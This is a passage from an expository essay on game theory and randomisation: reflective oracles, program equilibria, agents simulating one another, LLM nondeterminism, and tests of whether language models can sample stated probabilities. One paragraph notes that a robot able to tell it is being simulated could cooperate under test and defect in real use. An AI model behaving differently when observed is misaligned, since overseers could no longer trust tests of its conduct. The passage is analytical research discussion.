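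4. A rational player randomises only between options that tie exactly. If the record leads Bob to think that Ann will play heads with probability 0.127, he randomises only if

0.127 u(buy ice cream) + 0.873 u(eat crisps) = 0.127 u(drink cola) + 0.873 u(buy milkshake),

where u is the value he puts on each result.

5. Bob's tastes could be any numbers in some range, and they tell him nothing about Ann's, so his forecast doesn't depend on them. After ten days there are only finitely many possible records, and therefore only finitely many forecasts he could have reached. The chance that his tastes fit one of these equations exactly is zero.

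On every day, then, at least one player's forecast is badly wrong.

Players who care about the future are harder to analyse, because they might reward and punish each other in patterns that involve no randomising. Foster and Young rule this out using the fact that the game is nearly zero-sum. Suppose both players forecast well over a long stretch. Each can get about zero by tossing a fair coin, and one player's gain is roughly the other's loss, so neither can expect much more than zero. If Ann then almost never played heads, Bob would foresee it and win. Both must therefore randomise for many days in a row, which again requires ties that have no chance of occurring.

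The full theorem covers every two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all use every action, after small random amounts are added to the payoffs. The players may be as patient as we like, provided they discount the future at least slightly, and may use any learning rule based on the actions they have seen. Under Foster and Young's definition, a player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts shrinks to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

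An outside observer may still find regularities. If each player always makes the best reply to the other's past frequencies, those frequencies approach the equilibrium mix, even though neither player randomises. The failure of prediction also depends on the players' tastes staying fixed. If their private tastes varied randomly from day to day, as in Harsanyi's purification, each player would have stable odds that the other could learn.

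The theorem depends on perfect rationality too. A perfectly rational player must always choose the better side, even if it is better by only a billionth of a penny. In 2003 Foster and Young showed that players can stay close to equilibrium most of the time if they only nearly maximise their payoffs and drop a hypothesis about their opponent when it fails a statistical test. This may be the more relevant result for machines, which calculate with limited precision.

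### A grain of truth

An earlier theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who begin with probabilities for one another's policies and revise them as they play. The players learn to predict one another if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give a positive probability, however small, to the policies the others are using. In a repeated game, their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

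Beliefs that meet this condition are hard to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example of beliefs that do. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player thinks that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best reply to such beliefs is a policy of the same kind, so each player's real policy is one that the other had considered. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other's last move, the best reply may no longer be among the policies they consider.

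In matching pennies, players fail to learn to predict each other even when their beliefs are simple. Suppose each thinks the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Each keeps estimating the bias, and nearly every estimate makes one side strictly better to play. Each player therefore plays heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others, a strategy the other's beliefs rule out.

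Adding the missing policy to the list doesn't solve this, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. If Bob starts to consider Ann's real policy, his beliefs change, and so does his best reply. Ann must then consider Bob's new policy, which changes her own best reply, so Bob's list is missing her policy again. The players need a list that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that list, and finding a large one is called the grain-of-truth problem.

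John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that several reasonable requirements on such a list cannot all hold. His theorem covers repeated games like matching pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others and it is a disadvantage to have one's move known. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state the requirements as follows:

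- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** if a policy is on the list, so are simple variations on it, such as the same policy with heads and tails swapped.
- **Purity:** for every randomised policy on the list, there is also a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomised one gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
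- **Consistency:** each player always has a policy on the list that is a best reply to their beliefs, or very nearly.

These conditions conflict in matching pennies. By consistency, the list includes a near-best reply for Ann, and by purity it includes a deterministic version that is about as good given her beliefs. By caution and symmetry, the list also includes an opponent who always shows the opposite side to this version. By learnability, Ann would come to foresee this opponent's moves. She could then win every round, but her deterministic policy loses every round, so it cannot be a near-best reply.

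### Forecasters who randomise

Statisticians found a similar problem in forecasting, where there is no second player. Every morning a forecaster announces a probability of rain. The forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 70 per cent of the days with a forecast of 70 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast. In 1985 David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic method of forecasting is calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Any such method fails on the sequence in which it rains on every day with a forecast below 50 per cent and on no other days.

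Dean Foster, the statistician of Foster and Young's theorem, and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised method can succeed. As in the price-forecasting example, whoever controls the weather has to settle it before the day's draw. A simpler version that Foster published a year later works like this:

1. The forecaster uses only the figures 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent. For each figure, they keep a record of how many more or fewer rainy days there have been than it implied.
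2. If some figure's record is exactly right, they announce that figure.
3. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring figures such that it has rained too often for the lower one and too seldom for the higher one. This is because it can't rain too seldom for a forecast of 0 or too often for a forecast of 100.
4. They choose between the two at random, giving more weight to the figure with the smaller error. If there have been 5 rainy days too many at 60 per cent and 3 too few at 70 per cent, they announce 60 with probability 3/8 and 70 with probability 5/8.

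Rain tends to make the record for forecasts of 70 more accurate and the record for forecasts of 60 less accurate, and a dry day does the reverse. With these weights the two effects almost cancel, whether or not it rains. The remaining error is about as large as the gap between neighbouring figures, so a finer scale reduces it.

Calibration is much weaker than prediction in Foster and Young's sense. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated but misses the pattern. Foster and Vohra also showed that if players make best replies to calibrated forecasts of one another, the long-run frequencies of their actions approach a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through shared signals. This doesn't conflict with the 2001 theorem, because forecasts can match the average frequencies and still be wrong for individual days.

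### Reflective oracles

If two programs have each other's code, each might try to predict the other by running it. The first then runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the loop with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions programs could not answer themselves. A program can ask the oracle whether a program M prints 1 with probability greater than a number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability equals p exactly, the oracle may answer at random. The oracle is called reflective because M may itself use the oracle.

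Ismael's box becomes a program that queries the oracle about whether the program will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the program prints 1 | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either, at random |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |

Only the third row is consistent, with the oracle answering yes half the time and the program printing 1 half the time. The odds need not be even. A program that asks about 0.3 instead of 0.5 gets a yes with probability 0.7 and prints 1 with probability 0.3.

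A program cannot learn its exact odds by querying the oracle at many values of p and then change its behaviour to contradict the answers, because the answers become random when p equals those odds. The program can narrow the odds down, but it can never be sure which side of that value they are on. Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalisation of the fixed-point theorems behind Nash's result to prove that a single oracle can answer all such queries consistently.

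### From oracles to equilibrium

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let its utilities lie between 0 and 1, and give it a small comparison program that prints 1 with probability

(U(action 1) − U(action 2) + 1) / 2.

The program prints 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The environment that determines these utilities may include other agents, which need no special treatment.

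In matching pennies, let winning a round be worth 1 and losing be worth 0. If Bob plays heads with probability q, heads is worth q to Ann and tails is worth 1 − q, so her comparison program for heads prints 1 with probability q. If Ann plays heads with probability p, Bob's program for heads prints 1 with probability 1 − p. If q is above 1/2, the oracle's answers must make Ann play heads, so p is 1, and make Bob play tails, so q is 0, which is a contradiction. If q is below 1/2, the same reasoning makes q equal to 1, which is also a contradiction. So q is 1/2, and p must be 1/2 as well, because otherwise Bob would have a definite best reply and q would be 0 or 1.

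Fallenstein and colleagues show that this holds in general. The agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers the agents' questions correctly, and for every equilibrium of a game there is an oracle that produces it. Aumann and Brandenburger's account of mixed strategies did not explain why Column remains unsure what an indifferent Row will do. In this model, the oracle's tie-breaking keeps Column unsure. Neither agent gains by randomising, as the theorem about mixtures requires, but the oracle could not give them definite answers without contradicting itself.

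### Solving the grain-of-truth problem

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a list of policies that contains its own best replies. The list consists of every policy that a program with coin tosses and access to one fixed oracle can carry out, so it includes every policy that an ordinary program can carry out. The construction has three parts:

1. Some programs never finish and so have no definite odds of taking each action. The oracle fills in the missing probability.
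2. A player's beliefs are a weighted mixture of all the policies on the list, with every weight above zero. A program that can call the oracle can calculate with this mixture.
3. The player works out how good each action is on these beliefs and asks the oracle which is better. The player is then following a program that calls the oracle, so their policy is on the list.

Each player assigns a nonzero probability to what the others are really doing. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem hold, so the players' behaviour comes close to an equilibrium in any repeated game whose payoffs a program can calculate. The players have to know the game but not, as Leike and colleagues had thought, that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up playing each side about half the time.

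The construction gives up purity, one of Nachbar's four requirements. If all the programs are put in a numbered list, a contrary policy can ask the oracle on day t what program t is more likely to do, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic policy that these programs can implement is on the list. If such a policy is number 50, then on day 50 it takes an action that the contrary policy has no chance of taking, so no such policy can match the contrary policy every day.

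In principle, a rational agent never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy is a best reply to any beliefs it has. Leike and colleagues point out, however, that the agent typically can't compute this policy, even with the oracle. To break ties in a fixed way, a program would have to recognise when two values are exactly equal, and it can't because the oracle answers randomly when they are.

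Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because it adds random real numbers from a continuous range to the payoffs. Programs can calculate only countably many numbers, so the probability of drawing one of them is zero. A result can therefore fail for almost all real payoffs and still hold for every payoff that a program can calculate. Wyeth and colleagues add that the players' exact beliefs depend partly on the oracle, which assigns the odds for programs that never finish. These odds can be chosen so that heads and tails tie exactly.

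### What the oracle cannot do

No program can work as a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate one. Leike and colleagues describe a program that answers the first question on a list, then the first two, and so on, with finer and finer probabilities. At each stage it runs the programs that the questions are about for a limited number of steps, and it revises its earlier answers if it finds a contradiction. The answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. This oracle is limit-computable, meaning that the approximation eventually gets as close as one likes, but nobody can tell how close it is at any given stage. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to games with more than two actions.

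Players who don't know what game they are in may never reach an equilibrium, even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In an example by Leike and colleagues, Ann keeps repeating heads, heads, tails while Bob always plays heads. Ann wins two rounds in three and would win them all by always playing heads, and Bob could easily do better too. But each player started out nearly certain that changing their own behaviour would end all future reward. Because both keep earning some reward, neither risks testing this belief.

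Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The player draws a whole possible world, acts for a while as if it were real, and then draws again, so they eventually try what they had feared. If all players do this, the probability that each is making a near-best reply approaches 1, even in an unknown game. In the restaurant problem, random exploration only saved computation, but here it corrects beliefs that a Bayes-optimal player would never test.

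### Agents that predict themselves

Players in these models form beliefs about everyone except themselves. Meulemans and colleagues instead study agents that predict their own next action as well as what they will see. Two of these agents built from the same program tend to act alike and can learn that they do. Each then treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, as evidential decision theory recommends.

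Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let s be the probability an agent assigns to its copy making the same choice. The expected payoff is 3s for cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) for defecting, so the agent cooperates if s is above 5/7. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, so agents that predict one another well need not reach a Nash equilibrium if they also take account of how alike they are. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a different kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about these similarities.

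These agents also need a grain of truth, and each agent's beliefs must now cover the agent itself. Reflective oracles can provide this, but Meulemans and colleagues also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. It is a weighted mixture of programs that can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. The inductor leaves out the probability that a program never finishes, whereas a reflective oracle can assign that probability to any action. However, the agents can make only a limited number of queries per action, so they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. They must also all start with the same prior.

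### One oracle for everyone

All these results require the agents to share an oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must swerve left or right. They pass safely if both go left or both go right. One reflective oracle makes everyone who uses it go left, and another makes everyone go right. If each driver consults a different one, they crash. Each is certain that the other will go the same way, but an oracle's answers are correct only for programs that call that same oracle.

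The problem remains when programs approximate an oracle, because two programs that search in different orders may settle on different oracles. Even if both run the same search, one may stop at an early answer that the other has already revised.

Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify. They suggest that it may be reasonable for members of one culture or for the parts of a single mind. It would also suit copies of one program. Programs from rival companies would first have to agree on an oracle, and the theory does not explain how they would do so.

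## Predicting a machine by running or reading its program

No one can build a reflective oracle, but anyone who has a machine's program can try to predict the machine by running a copy of the program first, which nobody can do with a person. The copy will act as the original does if the predictor can give it the same inputs and the same random numbers.

### Learning the act or only the odds

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of simulation. In pure-strategy simulation, the predictor learns which action the machine will take. In mixed-strategy simulation, the predictor learns only the probability of each action, because the machine's random draw is unpredictable.

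Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice, who can simulate it first. If the robot picks one of the three moves at random, Alice can win every time with pure-strategy simulation, because it reveals the move the robot will make. With mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only that each move has a probability of 1/3, which doesn't help her. But if Bob rolls a die at home and sends a robot that can play only the move the die selected, both kinds of simulation reveal that move. Randomising can therefore protect Bob only if the robot makes the random choice itself.

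In rock-paper-scissors Bob wants to hide his robot's move, but in other games he wants Alice to trust the robot. Say that Alice can lend it $100,000 to invest. The table shows her payoff and then Bob's, in thousands of dollars:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob does better with a robot that defects whenever Alice might trust it, so she walks out and both get 0.

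Suppose Alice can pay 2 for a pure-strategy simulation and then trust the robot only if it will cooperate. She will not pay every time. If Bob always sent a cooperative robot, she would save the fee by trusting it blindly, and he would then be tempted to send one that defects. If the robot defects with probability d, blind trust is worth 20 − 120d to Alice and simulating is worth 20(1 − d) − 2, which are equal when d is 0.02. Bob gets 20 from a cooperative robot, and 100 from a defecting one if Alice trusts it blindly, so he is indifferent when she trusts blindly 20 per cent of the time and simulates the rest. In this equilibrium Alice averages 17.6 and Bob 20. The old outcome also remains possible, because Alice will walk out without simulating if she expects the robot to defect at least 90 per cent of the time.

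Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) show in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that lowering the fee usually does not make Alice simulate more often. With a fee of 1, she still simulates 80 per cent of the time, because that figure depends only on Bob's payoffs, but the robot now defects only 1 per cent of the time. Kovařík et al. assume that the robot cannot tell whether it is in a simulation, or cannot act on that knowledge. A robot that could do both would cooperate in the simulation and defect afterwards.

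Cooperation breaks down if Alice can learn only the probability that the robot will cooperate. Trusting a robot that cooperates with probability p gives her an expected payoff of 20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100, which is positive when p is above 100/120, or about 83.3 per cent.

1. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He could send one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time instead. Alice would still trust it after simulating it, and his average would rise from 20 to 20.8.
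2. The same reasoning takes him down to 85 per cent, where trusting the robot earns Alice just enough to cover her fee.
3. By the time Alice decides whether to trust the robot, she has already paid the fee, so Bob can go down to 83.3 per cent and average 33.3.
4. Trusting that robot is worth nothing to Alice, so she cannot recover the fee and has no reason to simulate. Bob then has no reason to cooperate at all, and Alice walks out.

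The 2024 paper proves that mixed-strategy simulation cannot make both players better off in any game where the robot can respond to Alice's move.

Alice can benefit from being able to trust the robot partially without it noticing. Suppose she can route the money through a safer but more heavily taxed country. She and Bob each get 10 if the robot cooperates, while she loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it defects. Partial trust is worth 35p − 25 to her, so full trust, worth 120p − 100, is better only if p is above 75/85, or about 88.2 per cent. If Bob sets p any lower, Alice switches to partial trust and his average falls from 29.4 to 11.8, so he has no reason to do so. At that threshold, full trust is still worth 5.9 to Alice, which is more than her fee.

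In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88.2 per cent robot 92 per cent of the time and one that always defects the other 8 per cent. Alice simulates the robot 31 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts partially.

| What Alice can find out for a fee of 2 | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The act | 17.6 | 20 |
| The odds | 0 | 0 |
| The odds, with partial trust possible | 3.4 | 17.2 |

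Alice and Bob are sometimes both better off if Alice can learn only the odds of what Bob's robot will do, rather than the act itself. Suppose Bob has to keep his profits from a successful deal in an account with a password. If Alice can foresee everything the robot will do, she can foresee the password and empty the account, so Bob refuses to deal with her. If she can learn only the odds, the robot can generate a random password and the deal can go ahead. Kovařík and colleagues add this to the partial-trust game and obtain a case where mixed-strategy simulation makes both players better off and pure-strategy simulation does not.

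### Programs that read each other

Between Alice and Bob's robot, only Alice can read the other. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which both sides can be read, because each player submits a program that receives the other's code as input. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects), two copies get 3 each. Anyone who submits a different program gets at most 1, so this is an equilibrium. It is fragile because, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, two programs of this type will defect against each other if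 their code differs slightly.

A less strict program would run its opponent and copy what the opponent does. But two such programs would run each other forever, which is the loop that reflective oracles avoid. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld solved this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. The program running it then cooperates too, and so on back up the chain, so the two original programs always cooperate. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average.

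A program that always defects against Oesterheld's gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, which is much less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Randomness is used here to end the regress, not to hide anything or break a tie, and it works only if each copy makes a new draw. If every copy started from the same seed and the first decided to simulate, all the others would too, and the chain would never end.

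The method can fail with three players. Each program would have to simulate two others with probability 0.95, which starts 1.9 new simulations on average, so their number can grow without limit. Simulating only one randomly chosen opponent is not enough in some games. If that opponent defects in the simulation, the program cannot determine whether the opponent defected first or was punishing the third player, and therefore which of them to punish.

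Cooper and colleagues deal with this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program looks for the first number below a threshold ε. If that number is first on the list, the program acts at once. If it is fourth, the program runs all the players' programs on shorter lists, with the first one, two or three numbers removed. Each copy is closer to the stopping point than the program that started it, so the process ends. The programs can also respond to a whole history of simulated moves, as players in a repeated game can, so they can sustain any achievable result that gives each player more than the other players could limit them to. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs relying on simulation cannot achieve all of these results without shared random numbers.

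Programs can also predict one another without randomness, by proving things about each other's code. One such program, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, no longer than some limit, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof about the other that depends on the other's finding one. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If it has a short enough proof, DupocBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that such a proof exists.

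Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on the length of proofs. CupodBot is the mirror image of DupocBot and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into an equally long proof about the swapped programs, so the two must make opposite choices. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it does so only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and the proof system proves only true statements. The researchers checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

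Proofs are much harder to find for a large neural network, whose code consists mostly of billions of numbers, but simulation still works. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a 2025 paper, has language models interpret the opponent's code without requiring a formal proof.

All this assumes that each player can see the code that will run. Duclaux and colleagues also study players who see less. If each player can always swap in a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other, every equilibrium in which the players don't randomise gives the same result as in the ordinary game, so cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma disappears. Tests have this weakness because a program can pass them all and still behave differently on other inputs. Testing therefore deters bad behaviour only if the program cannot tell a test from real use.

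### Where the random numbers come from

If Bob's robot uses a pseudorandom generator, Alice can predict what it will do only if she has the seed or enough computing power to work it out. Bob can therefore publish the program and keep only the seed secret.

Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, calculate how much randomness a player needs. The equilibrium of n rounds of matching pennies requires n random bits, one per round. Suppose Bob has only 20 random bits for 100 rounds. Once he has chosen his program, he has at most 2²⁰, or about a million, ways of playing. An opponent with unlimited computing power can list them all, play against the move that most of the remaining ones would make next, and cross out those that don't match Bob's actual move. Each time the opponent loses a round, they can cross out at least half of the remaining list. On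 average, the opponent wins at least 90 of the 100 rounds, a gain of at least 0.8 units per round. In general, a player who has only (1 − γ)n random bits for n rounds loses an average of at least γ units per round to such an opponent. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) extends the result to biased coins by counting entropy instead of bits.

An opponent with limited computing power cannot go through the list if it is long enough. If both players must finish in polynomial time, each can stretch a short seed into n pseudorandom moves, and neither can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another strategy. If a fast strategy won noticeably more often against the generator than it would against real coin tosses, its win rate could be used to tell the two apart, and no fast test can do that with a good generator.

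Such generators exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Budinich and Fortnow prove that the game has approximate equilibria with very few random bits exactly when one-way functions exist. Most computer scientists believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Under a further assumption, a player who can compute for longer than the opponent needs even fewer random bits, growing only as the logarithm of n.

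Using randomness may also carry a penalty. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, consider rock-paper-scissors between players who choose programs, where a deterministic program lowers its player's payoff by 1 and a randomising one lowers it by 2. This game has no Nash equilibrium. Whatever the opponent does, some single move does at least as well as any mixture and avoids the extra penalty, so neither player will randomise in equilibrium. But if neither randomises, at least one of them could do better by switching to another move. The argument works however small the extra penalty is, because any penalty turns the indifference in the theorem about mixtures into a strict preference for not randomising.

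A game may have no equilibrium if time is limited, even when programs can toss coins without lowering their payoff. A program that makes at most T tosses gives each move a probability of some whole number divided by 2ᵀ, which is never exactly the 1/3 needed in rock-paper-scissors. A program can reach 1/3 by tossing twice, playing rock on heads-heads, paper on heads-tails and scissors on tails-heads, and trying again on tails-tails, but no fixed time limit guarantees that it will finish. If computing lowers the payoff after 10,000 steps, there is again no exact equilibrium.

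These failures matter less than they may seem to. A program that stops after 10,000 tosses and plays rock if they were all tails is so close to an even mix that no opponent could gain a meaningful advantage. If randomising carries a direct penalty, a player using the even mix does worse than with the best reply by at most that penalty, and a computer can generate a random number with very little computation. Halpern and Pass also prove that, under natural conditions, equilibria exist when randomising carries no penalty. They suggest that the penalty may matter more for people, who are bad at acting randomly, and could explain why rock-paper-scissors champions do not play all three moves equally often.

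### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Someone who has a language model and the prompt can't always predict its answer by running it, even at temperature 0, where the model makes no random draws. When Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at that setting, it got 80 different answers.

The variation begins with rounding. Computers store most of these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. If a computer starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, the 0.1 is lost in rounding and the result is 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, the result is 0.1. A model's scores come from an enormous number of additions, and doing them in a different order can change the last digits of the scores.

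The variation comes mainly from how servers handle requests. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and it splits up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers blamed the parallel processors in graphics chips, which may finish their parts of a sum in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines showed that this is not the main cause. Repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result each time, and the usual calculations for producing a token don't depend on which processor finishes first.

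This usually makes no visible difference, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that a change in the last digit can reverse the order of two tokens with almost the same score. The rest of the answer then follows from a different word. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering, because a small early difference can change the whole chain of thought.

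The server uses no chance device here and would give the same answers to exactly the same set of requests. A user cannot predict the answers because they depend on other people's requests, which the user cannot see. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a fixed seed does not remove this variation because it controls only the random draw. When the temperature is above 0, the rounding also shifts the probabilities from which the model draws. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that this effect is significant for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1.

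The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which engineers call batch invariance. With this change, Thinking Machines got the same answer all 1,000 times. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. In one test of 50 runs, the normal mode produced up to 18 different answers and the new mode produced only one. Users can also set a seed for each request in the new mode, which lets them repeat answers exactly at higher temperatures.

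Batch invariance slowed the server by about 34 per cent on average in LMSYS's tests, compared with about 62 per cent for the original method. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could cut the output of a whole batch by 56 per cent. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches so that each stage of the calculation always has the same size, which lets the server keep most of its faster methods.

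Besides changes in the batch, scores can vary when a server splits a long prompt into pieces or reuses results stored from an earlier request. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, under all these conditions. With the model Llama3.1-8B, most set-ups gave identical scores throughout, but with Gemma3-4B every set-up produced some mismatches. One version of vLLM's repeatable mode gave matching scores in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. The researchers compared every digit of the scores, so a mismatch did not necessarily change the answer.

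The outputs of their own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also give a computer-checked proof that neither other requests nor stored results can affect its output when the prompt and seed are the same. Vosti produced text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable modes, though more slowly than the ordinary modes of either program. The guarantee covers one model on one fixed set-up, so someone running a copy on a different type of graphics chip may still get a different answer.

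## Whether language models can randomise

At any temperature above 0, a language model draws every token at random, and engineers have to work hard to make it give the same answer twice. This randomness does not guarantee that the model can play a mixed strategy, which assigns a particular probability to each action. The model has to select the right probabilities, and its actions then have to follow them.

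### Random words and random actions

A language model samples individual tokens rather than whole actions. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, point out that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token. To go left 30 per cent of the time, a model needs token probabilities that give all the answers meaning "left" a combined probability of 0.3. If it reasons before it answers, the random draws are spread over hundreds of words, and the reasoning often determines the action before the model names it.

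Even when each action is a single token, a higher temperature may not help. Under the softmax rule with temperature T, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their scores. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found gaps of more than 14 in GPT-4o. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of 14/ln(7/3), or about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

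Gu and colleagues show what this could mean for security. A model guards four servers and can inspect one per request, and an attacker who knows how often it inspects each one attacks the server it inspects least. The model's best strategy is to inspect all four equally often, which still lets 75 per cent of attacks succeed. The prompt specified equal probabilities, but Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70 per cent of 1,024 separate requests, server B in 30 per cent and the other two almost never, so an attacker could succeed 99.9 per cent of the time.

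### Following a stated probability

Foster tests the two steps separately on six models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three that anyone can download, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. In the simpler task, which has no opponent, the model must choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1/100 to 99/100, and otherwise choose another letter. Each instruction has 12 versions, which use three pairs of letters, swap the letters' roles and list them in both orders, so a habit of picking a certain letter, or the first one listed, cancels out in the totals. In the main tests, each reply comes from a new conversation.

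When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen chose the more likely letter every time. Luna chose the less likely one 6 times in 960, and Nemotron 46 times in 3,840. Reasoning raised Qwen's average error from 9 percentage points to 18. When the models answered immediately, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 roughly halved Qwen's error, but Gemma never chose the less likely letter at any temperature that still gave usable answers.

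Many of the replies describe an imagined draw, which is only as random as the number the model makes up. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number between 0 and 1, its answers averaged 0.55 with a standard deviation of only 0.11. If a model's numbers cluster like this, an event that should happen a quarter of the time, whenever the number is below 0.25, will almost never happen. GPT-4o gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls when asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, and 37 in 52 per cent of calls when told not to pick 42.

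Earlier experiments found the same pattern. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a probability of 49 per cent, and the models answered "0" nearly every time. In a more realistic task, five models had to assign an ambiguous genetic sequence to one of two genes, which already had 1,000 and 1,500 matches. All five worked out that they should pick the first gene 40 per cent of the time, but they almost never picked it. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for 1,000 samples from each of 15 distributions. When the models gave one number per request, ten of the 11 failed the statistical test on every distribution. When they wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, the best model passed 40 per cent of the tests and the median model passed 7 per cent.

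A model writing a list can compensate for its earlier answers, and Foster gets a similar effect by showing models a record of their choices. Foster told six models to choose between two letters with equal probability ten times in a row. Five came close to an even split by switching letters in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions, which makes them about as easy to predict as the machine that alternates between heads and tails. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while a fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences in 48.

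### Selecting the probabilities

Foster's other task is the lopsided game of matching pennies, in which k multiplies Row's prize for matching on Top. In equilibrium, only Column's play depends on k. The prompt describes a single round against "another participant" and says nothing about equilibrium or randomising. The models played both roles, with these results when they reasoned first:

| Model | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
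|---|---|---|---|---|
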